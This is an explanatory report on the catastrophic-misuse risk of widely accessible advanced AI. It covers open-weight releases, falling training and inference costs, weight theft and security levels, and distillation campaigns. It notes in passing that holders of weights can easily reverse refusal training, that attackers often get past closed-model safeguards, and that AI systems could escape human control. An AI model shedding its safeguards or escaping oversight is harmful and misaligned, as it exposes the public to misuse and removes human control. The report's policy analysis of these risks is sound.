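# Catastrophic risk from widespread access to advanced AI over the next decade and beyond

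## What does widespread access to advanced AI mean?

Access to an AI capability is widespread when almost anyone who wants it can get it and no company or government can refuse them. At first, the few developers that build the most capable AI systems control access to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and most people can use such a model only through a website or app that the developer runs and can switch off. Later, the same capabilities appear in models that other companies publish for free download, in stolen or imitated copies, and in cheaper systems. Wider access to most capabilities is good, but a few are worrying, such as skilled help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, because a single malicious user might kill thousands of people or more.

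### Weights, training and inference

A language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, as Krywko explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), an algorithm processes vast amounts of text and adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model can predict text and then write it. The weights store much of what the model has learned. Each time someone types a question, a computer uses the finished weights to calculate an answer, a process called inference. Training is the large expense, and the developer pays it before anyone uses the model. Anyone who obtains the finished weights avoids that expense and pays only for inference.

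The file that holds a model's weights is small compared with what went into making it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The chipmaker AMD puts the file at about 1.56 terabytes, small enough for one ordinary external hard drive, and ran the model on eight data-center chips. That is far more hardware than a home computer has, but a mid-sized company could afford it, and many people could afford to rent the chips by the hour.

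A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, while anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines "open-weight" more strictly, requiring the developer to also supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model), a full account of the model's design, and enough code to run it on any input. Access to closed models also varies. Some developers let people use a model only inside an app, others accept requests from customers' own software, and some let customers give the model extra training, or "fine-tuning", on the developer's machines.

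Calling a model "open source" rather than "open-weight" normally implies that outsiders also get its training code and data. Most published models don't meet this standard. Withholding the code and data makes it harder to learn what went into a model, but does little to hinder misuse, because the weights and some basic code are enough to run the model and change how it behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to the weights as the pressing question for governance largely for this reason.

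### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that keeps its model closed can monitor what people ask of it, and so may notice someone working toward an attack. It can also use separate programs to block dangerous requests and answers, ban abusive customers, and withdraw or repair a model that turns out to be dangerous. Once the weights are published, people can run the model on their own machines and leave out the filters. The developer can't see what they ask, cut off their access, or recall the copies they have downloaded.

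The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that these losses are permanent. One safeguard, refusal training, is part of the file itself. It teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI found that safeguards hardly got in the way when it tested the hacking skills of recent open-weight models. Websites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual users, but determined ones find another copy.

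The developer keeps some legal rights. Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3 lets anyone run, alter, copy and sell the model, but a company that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement. Such terms can bind an identifiable business with assets, but they are much weaker against anyone else. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's published models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the license forbade it.

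Closed models can still be misused. Attackers get past their safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and criminals have used ChatGPT for malware and fraud. But the developer of a closed model can react after something goes wrong.

Against these losses stand real benefits, and any policy that restricts publication has to count them as costs:

- Privacy: a hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers and send no sensitive data to anyone.
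- Research: outside scientists can examine and modify the model itself, which some safety research requires, and groups without the money to train a model can adapt one, for instance to a language that large companies neglect.
- Competition: small firms can build on a strong model without asking a rival for permission.
- Independence from one supplier: a provider cannot change, reprice or discontinue a model that its users already hold.

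Even critics accept much of this. In a letter published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), two US senators criticized the company for letting a model leak but also warned that centralizing AI in a few firms could stifle innovation. The size of the benefits is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models, so they had to infer it from older work on open science and open-source software.

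### Using a model, holding it, and being able to make one

"Access" covers three situations that call for different policies: using a hosted service, holding the weights, and being able to train an equivalent model.

A person who uses a hosted service depends on its provider, which can refuse to serve them or run out of computing capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand. Once a model is published, other companies can host it too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, sees this as part of the commercial appeal of publishing for a Chinese developer short of chips, because other firms' data centers can serve the model. It also means that a user banned by one host can try another.

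Someone who has a model's weights needs only hardware to run it, not a host. People usually get the weights through publication, but they can also get them through theft or a leak. They can then keep the model for decades and train it further.

The ability to train an equivalent model is the most demanding form of access, because it takes computing power, data and skilled people. It is also the one form that a developer cannot prevent by guarding its own files. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which explained why the company was withholding its model GPT-2, acknowledged that some researchers already had the technical capacity to reproduce it. The company argued that withholding the model would limit how many organizations did so at first and allow time for discussion. Account rules can govern hosted use, and release rules can govern the weights, at least until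 they leak, but neither stops a capable outsider from training an equivalent model.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The history of these releases is short. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, but held it back, fearing people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released the model in stages, smallest version first, and published the full weights nine months after the announcement, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In February 2023 Meta offered its model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but about a week after the first requests came in, the whole model was on the 4chan forum for anyone to download, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its model R1 under a license that allows almost any use, and described its performance as on a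 par with o1, a leading closed model from OpenAI (DeepSeek, 2025). In July 2026 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, first selling it as a hosted service and then releasing the weights on July 27, as Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* placed it behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of the others the company had tested. By early November the company had published a successor, K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

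OpenAI and Meta each tried to control who got its model and when, while DeepSeek and Moonshot wanted everyone to have theirs. GPT-2 was also much less capable than later models. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and users often needed several tries to get a good passage. Its harmless first months therefore provide very little evidence of what happens when a company publishes a model close to the best in the world.

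### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

What a policy on access can achieve depends on what it tries to restrict. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two aims. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given time, for example by limiting how many developers can build the giant computing clusters that train them. A fixed-capability target covers one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. The frontier stays expensive to reach because the best model at any date tends to need more computing power than the last, while a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year.

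GPT-2, which OpenAI had thought too risky to publish, cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that in January 2026 he could train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a standard set of tests in about three hours on a single eight-chip machine, for roughly $73.

Toner compares AI to nuclear weapons. Governments can track uranium and enrichment plants because a bomb needs a lot of both. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would have to watch more and more people, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion for the traces of uranium in the soil, and the inspections would still become less effective. This has not happened with uranium, but the resources needed to build an AI system with a given capability do keep shrinking.

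The level of AI capability needed for catastrophic misuse is mostly fixed. Someone planning an attack needs only a model good enough for the job, and the job does not become harder when a better model appears elsewhere. Toner notes that chip export controls are useless for stopping anyone "from stacking 8 GPUs in their basement" (GPUs are the chips that run these models). AMD ran Kimi K3 on eight GPUs, though those were expensive data-center chips.

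Toner considers an objection in a footnote. The frontier might still matter because defenders with the newest models could protect everyone against attackers with older ones, in which case what counts as "good enough" would keep changing. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and that seems right. A software company can use a better model to find and repair its flaws before attackers exploit them, but it is less obvious that a better model helps people who have already caught an engineered virus. Toner also leaves out of the argument two dangers that do depend on the frontier, AI systems that escape human control and a race between great powers.

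### A decade or more

Counting from the end of 2026, "a decade or more" means the late 2030s and beyond. Over that period, the subject divides into two questions: who will have today's frontier capabilities in ten years, and what the frontier will be by then.

Past trends give some basis for forecasting who will have access to today's capabilities, and GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how much that can change in seven years. The frontier is much harder to foresee. In those seven years it moved from a program that wrote shaky paragraphs to models that AISI tests on a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats everything from a plateau near current abilities to a dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030, so the range for 2036 can hardly be narrower.

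The two answers also affect each other. If progress at the frontier stalled, today's abilities would probably keep spreading, and defenders' tools would not be much better than attackers'. If progress continues or speeds up, defenders may have far stronger tools, but each new dangerous ability at the frontier will also start getting cheaper. If the decade brings transformative AI, meaning AI that can automate most research or change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, experience with the models of 2026 may be a poor guide to either question.

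## How fast does a given AI capability get cheaper?

A dollar of AI training buys more every year, for two separate reasons. Chipmakers sell hardware that does more calculations for the money, and researchers find algorithms that reach the same result with fewer calculations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combined the two into one quantity, compute efficiency, meaning how much model performance a given investment in training will buy. In their notation an investment of *i* dollars buys *b* calculations, and *b* calculations produce a model with performance *p*:

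b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

AI hardware and algorithms both improve over time, and the savings from each multiply. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

### More people reach a given level, and the leaders go further

Rising compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which helps everyone, including those already in front. Tucker and colleagues described both effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), for AI systems that learn from less data. Pilz and colleagues later applied the idea to spending on compute.

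In a hypothetical example, a model gains an ability, Capability X, once its performance passes some threshold. Three actors might want it: a large investor at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. At first, none of them can train a model that good. The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the company after the second, and the individual or small group after the third. By then the large investor, still on the same budget, has a model far beyond the threshold for X and may have found a Capability Y that nobody else can reach.

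This simple version wrongly assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues go on to relax each assumption. Frontier budgets have grown, which lengthens the lead of the top developers. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading developers also lengthen their lead by keeping their best algorithms secret, and some design their own chips. But a published or stolen model shortens the lead, because it gives Capability X to the individual at once. We can therefore use training costs to estimate roughly the latest date at which a capability will become widely available, though it may well happen sooner.

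Some dangerous tools were never expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. For specialized models like this, the large investor may have a negligible head start.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer on a small fixed budget with a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, but the frontier developer's lead in effective compute (raw compute multiplied by those gains) grows every year. Whether its lead in performance lasts depends on how performance is measured. On any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, both developers end up near the top and the gap shrinks to nothing. On a measure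 with no maximum, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The same ability can often be measured against either a fixed level of capability or the moving frontier. A programmer who wants a model to get tasks of a few hours right will eventually find the cheap model as good as the expensive one, while one who wants to hand over longer and longer tasks will keep paying for the frontier model. Help with one particular weapon requires a fixed level of capability, so it looks more like the first case. An attacker can therefore eventually get the help they need from a model that is far behind the frontier in general.

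### From a billion dollars to a million

A little algebra shows how long catching up takes. Suppose a capability costs *C* dollars to train today and the cost falls *k*-fold every year. After *t* years it costs C/k^t. It comes within a budget of *B* dollars when C/k^t = B, which gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

Suppose the capability costs $1 billion today. The next table shows how long it takes until a small company with $1 million can afford it, and until an individual with $10,000 can.

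| Yearly fall in cost | Down to $1 million | Down to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 years | 16.6 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 5 years |

The result depends much more on *k* than on the starting cost. If the capability costs $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the dates in the middle row are only about two years later. But a policy has to last a decade if the cost falls twofold each year, and three years if it falls tenfold.

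The cost of training GPT-2 fell roughly 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2026, which gives one real-world value of *k*. But GPT-2 is a single model, and a small one by current standards.

### Hardware

Hardware is the steadier of the two trends. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that calculations per dollar on chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. Chips that work with less precise numbers provided a further gain of up to tenfold over the period.

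In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of using AI falls 13-fold a year. They call this six times faster than the fall in the price of compute. If they are comparing exponential rates, which is the only reading that makes sense of their similar comparison with electricity, this implies that compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year, close to the older estimate.

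If hardware improvements alone cut training costs 1.4-fold a year, the cost of a billion-dollar training run would take about 20 years to fall to a million dollars. Any faster decline has to come from better algorithms.

### Algorithms

Estimates vary widely. The usual reference for past progress is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models. They estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year.

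Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where those gains came from. They took a small modern language model, swapped its newer components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than twofold, and all of them together by less than tenfold. From earlier studies, they estimated that innovations they could not test, such as better training data, contributed less than another factor of ten. The combined gain for small models is therefore less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

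Most of the missing gains seem to come from changes that help more as models grow. The main one is the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, which today's large language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and got a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain depends on size.

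The extrapolation is very long, since the biggest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. The exact totals are also sensitive to the slope of the LSTM line. Still, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that new algorithms help more at large scale. It also considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm does nothing for a developer that lacks the compute to exploit it. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes equal gains at every scale, but the paper allows that the gains may grow substantially with the training budget.

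If this is right, *k* is not a constant, and the formula overestimates how fast costs fall in the last stretch. New algorithms help most at the scale of a capability that costs a billion dollars today. As the capability gets cheaper, the training run that produces it shrinks, and each further innovation saves less. Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of algorithmic progress may have yielded only about a 20-fold saving for very small runs, less than the 32-fold they credit to hardware. GPT-2 fits this reasonably well. Hardware accounts for part of the 2.5-fold yearly fall in its cost, which leaves about 1.8-fold for algorithms and everything else.

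A different kind of measurement gives much faster rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* deals with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and stops at 2023. *Catch-up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 2023 to 2025 and counts every kind of improvement. For each of a range of scores on an index that averages ten tests, it tracks the least compute anyone had used to train a model that good. That minimum fell 16-fold a year using the median across scores, and nearly 60-fold using a weighted average.

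The post distinguishes this catch-up rate from progress at the frontier, and catch-up is clearly more relevant to the spread of capabilities. It should also be faster, because once one developer has a strong model, others know it is possible and can train smaller models on its outputs. But the estimates are uncertain. Depending on the score, they range from a twofold yearly fall to a 30,000-fold one, and some rest on only two models. Critics replied that later developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests, and that newer "reasoning" models need less training compute partly because they do more computation each time someone uses them. The author and one of the critics disagreed less than the argument suggests. The author forecast a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200, while the critic forecast that matching a particular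 DeepSeek model's score would take about 13 times less training compute a year later.

Adding hardware at 1.4-fold a year, the billion-dollar capability comes down to a million dollars in about:

- 6.4 years with the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues estimate
- 5 years with Ho and colleagues' estimate
- 2.2 years with the 16-fold catch-up rate

The last figure is a poor guide to a whole decade, because it covers two years in which the industry was learning a new way to train models, and it depends on someone else having already paid for a stronger model. For total training costs, a three- to tenfold drop per year looks more defensible. At that rate, the thousandfold fall would take three to six years. The decline probably slows once costs are below a million dollars.

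### The price of running a model

Most people who use a dangerous capability will not have trained the model themselves, so the cost of inference matters at least as much as the cost of training. It has also fallen faster. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Early in 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions took OpenAI's o3 and cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

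The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The average of 13-fold a year is therefore a poor guide to the decline in year eight. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early fall is steep because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. The fall in price may also overstate the fall in cost. In a comment under the article, Nils H. Lehr noted that AI companies run at a loss, so investors pay for part of the decline.

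Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given capability fell somewhat more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They tried to separate technical progress from competition by looking only at open-weight models, which carry little markup because any company can host them. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. They also found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because frontier models grew and spent longer on each problem. A new capability may therefore cost more to use at first than the last one did, and still become cheap later.

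Hardware has also become better suited to running AI. In a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

For someone who wants to run a model privately, where no hosting company can refuse them, memory is often the harder limit. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has around 32 gigabytes, so holding the weights alone would take about 44 cards, and the text the model is working on needs additional memory. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each word, which reduces calculation but not memory, because any of the weights may be needed for the next word.

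Capabilities usually reach home computers through smaller models that do about as well as older large ones. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. This means that a much smaller model may match Kimi K3's scores within a year, not that Kimi K3 itself will run on such a card. Scores can also overstate how capable small models are.

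### Are the weights enough?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that the growing reliance on inference makes a model's weights less useful on their own. Developers get better results by letting a model work on a problem for longer, which costs more each time. If a model does its best work only with a large amount of computing power, someone who steals or downloads it and runs it on one machine would get much less capability than the developer has. Whoever controls the data centers would then keep some control over models that are already public.

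Ord later added that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, improves models mainly by teaching them to make use of longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but doubts that the cost burden lasts. In April 2025 a model had to output about 43 million tokens (fragments of words) to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed 5 million. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. If costs fall tenfold a year, the fastest rate the article describes as likely, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

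Ord's argument is therefore strong for a year or two after a capability appears, and weaker afterward. High inference costs also limit some kinds of misuse more than others. They will constrain a criminal business that wants to run thousands of copies of a model day and night for years, but a person who needs one good answer may be able to pay $50,000 for it on the first day.

The Epoch article gives reasons why the fall might slow. A model below some size probably can't do general, independent work, however well it is trained. Small models trained from larger ones also tend to be more brittle, which may not show up in ordinary tests. That brittleness would be a bigger problem in an attack that takes weeks of varied work than in a multiple-choice exam.

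### An AI scientist for a few million dollars?

Small differences in these rates compound into enormous ones over a longer period, and the arithmetic is easy to get wrong. In 2023 Barnett and Besiroglu estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model that matches human scientists. They asked how much text an expert judge would need to read to tell the model's scientific writing from a human's. The better the model, the more text the judge needs, and once that amount exceeds a whole paper, the model in effect matches a human scientist. They estimated that training such a model would take about 10^35 FLOP, ten billion times what GPT-4 took.

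One essay on AI proliferation starts from this figure and assumes that a dollar buys about three times as much effective compute each year. It concludes that a leading developer could afford the training run by the early 2030s, and that the price would drop to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of that decade. It caps the gains at 250-fold for hardware, because chip components cannot shrink below the size of atoms, and at 10,000-fold for algorithms.

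The price cannot fall that far under these ceilings, which together allow at most a 2.5 million-fold reduction. The essay bases its costs on a $5,000 chip in 2023. Suppose, generously, that this chip does 10^15 calculations a second and runs continuously at full speed for five years. It then delivers about 3 × 10^19 calculations per dollar, so 10^35 calculations cost about $3 quadrillion. Dividing by 2.5 million leaves roughly $1.3 billion, about 250 times the $5 million price. The true figure would be higher, because Nvidia's H100, a chip of about that speed, sold for several times $5,000, and this estimate leaves out idle time and the cost of electricity. Even without ceilings, a threefold yearly improvement from 2023 would not bring the price down to $5 million until about 2041.

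This offers little reassurance. The essay treats 10^35 FLOP as an upper bound because human scientists learn without reading billions of papers, so better methods than brute scale must exist. Under the same generous assumptions and ceilings, the cost of any capability that needs up to about 4 × 10^32 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, roughly 40 million times the compute used for GPT-4, could still fall to $5 million. A model also does not have to pass for a scientist in every discipline before it can help someone with a single virus.

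## By what routes do capabilities spread beyond the leading developers?

Falling costs would eventually make a capability widely available on their own. Most people get it sooner, because another company has already paid to train the model and then publishes it, sells access to it, or has it stolen. Competitors can also train their own models on the model's outputs or build an equivalent from scratch.

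### Why companies publish their weights

Moonshot AI is short of computing capacity, so publishing Kimi K3 made commercial sense because other firms could host the model. Kyle Chan told Krywko that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access for customers' software after others start hosting it. Moonshot is younger and has less money than the largest American developers, and wide use gives it influence it couldn't otherwise buy. American export controls have kept the most advanced chips from Chinese developers since 2022, which makes the strategy more attractive, although Chan doesn't think the controls fully explain it.

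Moonshot also published software that makes K3 more efficient and stable to run. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that within about a day of the release, computing platforms built on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips could run K3. K3's users therefore do not depend on the American chipmaker Nvidia.

The Chinese government encourages publication too. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China reported that China's State Council had directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State investment funds and subsidized computing help the developers bear heavy losses. The chairmen believe the aim is to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. They are campaigning for American alternatives, so their account of Chinese motives deserves more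 caution than their adoption figures, which come from the companies.

Publishing also helps Chinese developers learn from one another. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that this open ecosystem lets China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

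OpenAI and Google also publish some models, but keep their most capable ones for paid services. A company's competitive position seems to predict its policy fairly well, since the leaders sell access to their best models while the companies behind them publish theirs. If so, a developer that catches up has less reason to keep publishing, and today's supply of strong open-weight models depends on a commercial situation that could change within a few years.

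### How widely American firms use Chinese models

The House inquiry looked closely at three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only after an independent developer recognized the underlying model.

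Investigators chose these three companies, so the examples can't show what share of American businesses use Chinese models. Spending figures wouldn't show it either, since Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups also wrote to the US government to oppose limits on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

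Although none of this use is dangerous in itself, it creates a large group of respectable businesses that would lose money if governments restricted publication. It also pays for an industry of hosts, tools and engineers that makes the same models easier for everyone to run.

### One release is enough

If twenty developers can each build a dangerous model, how careful must they be? Suppose each has a 5% chance of publishing it, whether because it misjudges the danger or because it doesn't care. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 64%. In general, with *n* developers who each publish with probability *p*, it is

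1 − (1 − p)^n

| Developers able to publish | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

Capabilities can spread through what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Even when every developer means well, some will underestimate how harmful a release would be, and the developer with the lowest estimate is the one that acts. A release can therefore happen even when the group's average estimate is sensible.

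Real developers do not decide independently. They read the same research and run similar tests, so they are more likely to be all right or all wrong. In the extreme case where all twenty rely on one test with a 5% chance of missing the danger, the risk of a release is 5% rather than 64%, but if the test fails, any of them may publish. Developers also differ in how cautious they are. If one has a policy of publishing every model it makes, the restraint of the other nineteen affects only when a dangerous model is released.

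Halving *p* to 2.5% for all twenty developers lowers the overall chance from 64% to 40%. But the number of capable developers tends to grow as training gets cheaper, so each would have to become more careful every year to keep the total risk constant.

### Theft

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets what the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make. The standard analysis is a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, ranging from ordinary hacking to bribing or coercing employees and tampering with hardware before it arrives. Some are within reach of one skilled person, others only of a state. They then defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

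| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
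| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's researchers thought the fifth level was unattainable at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. They also recommended the more ordinary measures of keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and narrowing the connections through which a copy could leave.

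Limiting outgoing traffic works because weights are large. Copying Kimi K3's file of about 1.56 terabytes out of a data center would take around three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take two weeks, and the developer might detect it in that time. Anthropic included limits of this kind when it raised its security standard in May 2025. It said the new standard should stop most attackers outside governments, but did not claim protection from state-backed teams or sophisticated insiders. The standard is roughly equivalent to RAND's third security level, with part of the insider threat left out.

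The best-documented leaks and thefts so far have not involved a company's leading commercial model. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers. In early 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed. The US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The secrets concerned chips and data-center software, not model weights.

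This short list is weak evidence that theft is rare. An intelligence service that had copied a frontier model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out. The service would also have good reason not to share its copy, so the theft would give the model to one more government but not to the public. The people responsible for the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, by contrast, wanted everyone to have the files. Both leaks began with someone the company had trusted with a copy, which suggests that lending weights to partners is riskier than it looks.

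### Why nobody can recall a copy

No developer or court can list everyone who holds a copy of a downloaded model, and users soon change their copies by compressing them, training them further, renaming them and building them into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that tracing these modified versions is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. Outsiders did not know the origin of Composer 2, for example, until one of them investigated.

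Owners who are willing to give up a model may still need time to replace it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, though it could drop most of its others almost at once. Owners can also simply keep a model they don't want to give up. IANS reports that a Chinese military project called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet, where no update, license change or takedown order can reach them. Once a thief has passed on a stolen model, it is as hard to recall as a published one.

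### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer acquire some of the capabilities of a competitor's model without obtaining its weights. The developer sends many tasks to the stronger "teacher" model, discards the bad answers, and trains its own "student" model to imitate the rest. Answers that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the method along with the result. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer can use those grades to train the student by trial and error.

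Distillation can require only a small number of examples. The Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to companies short of chips because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times. Leading developers routinely distill their own models in this way to make cheaper versions.

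The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Since Anthropic does not sell access in China, the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

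OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House committee that month. It said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers and had found new ways to disguise its requests, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

The US government then went further than either company. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six developers and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of acquiring such data.

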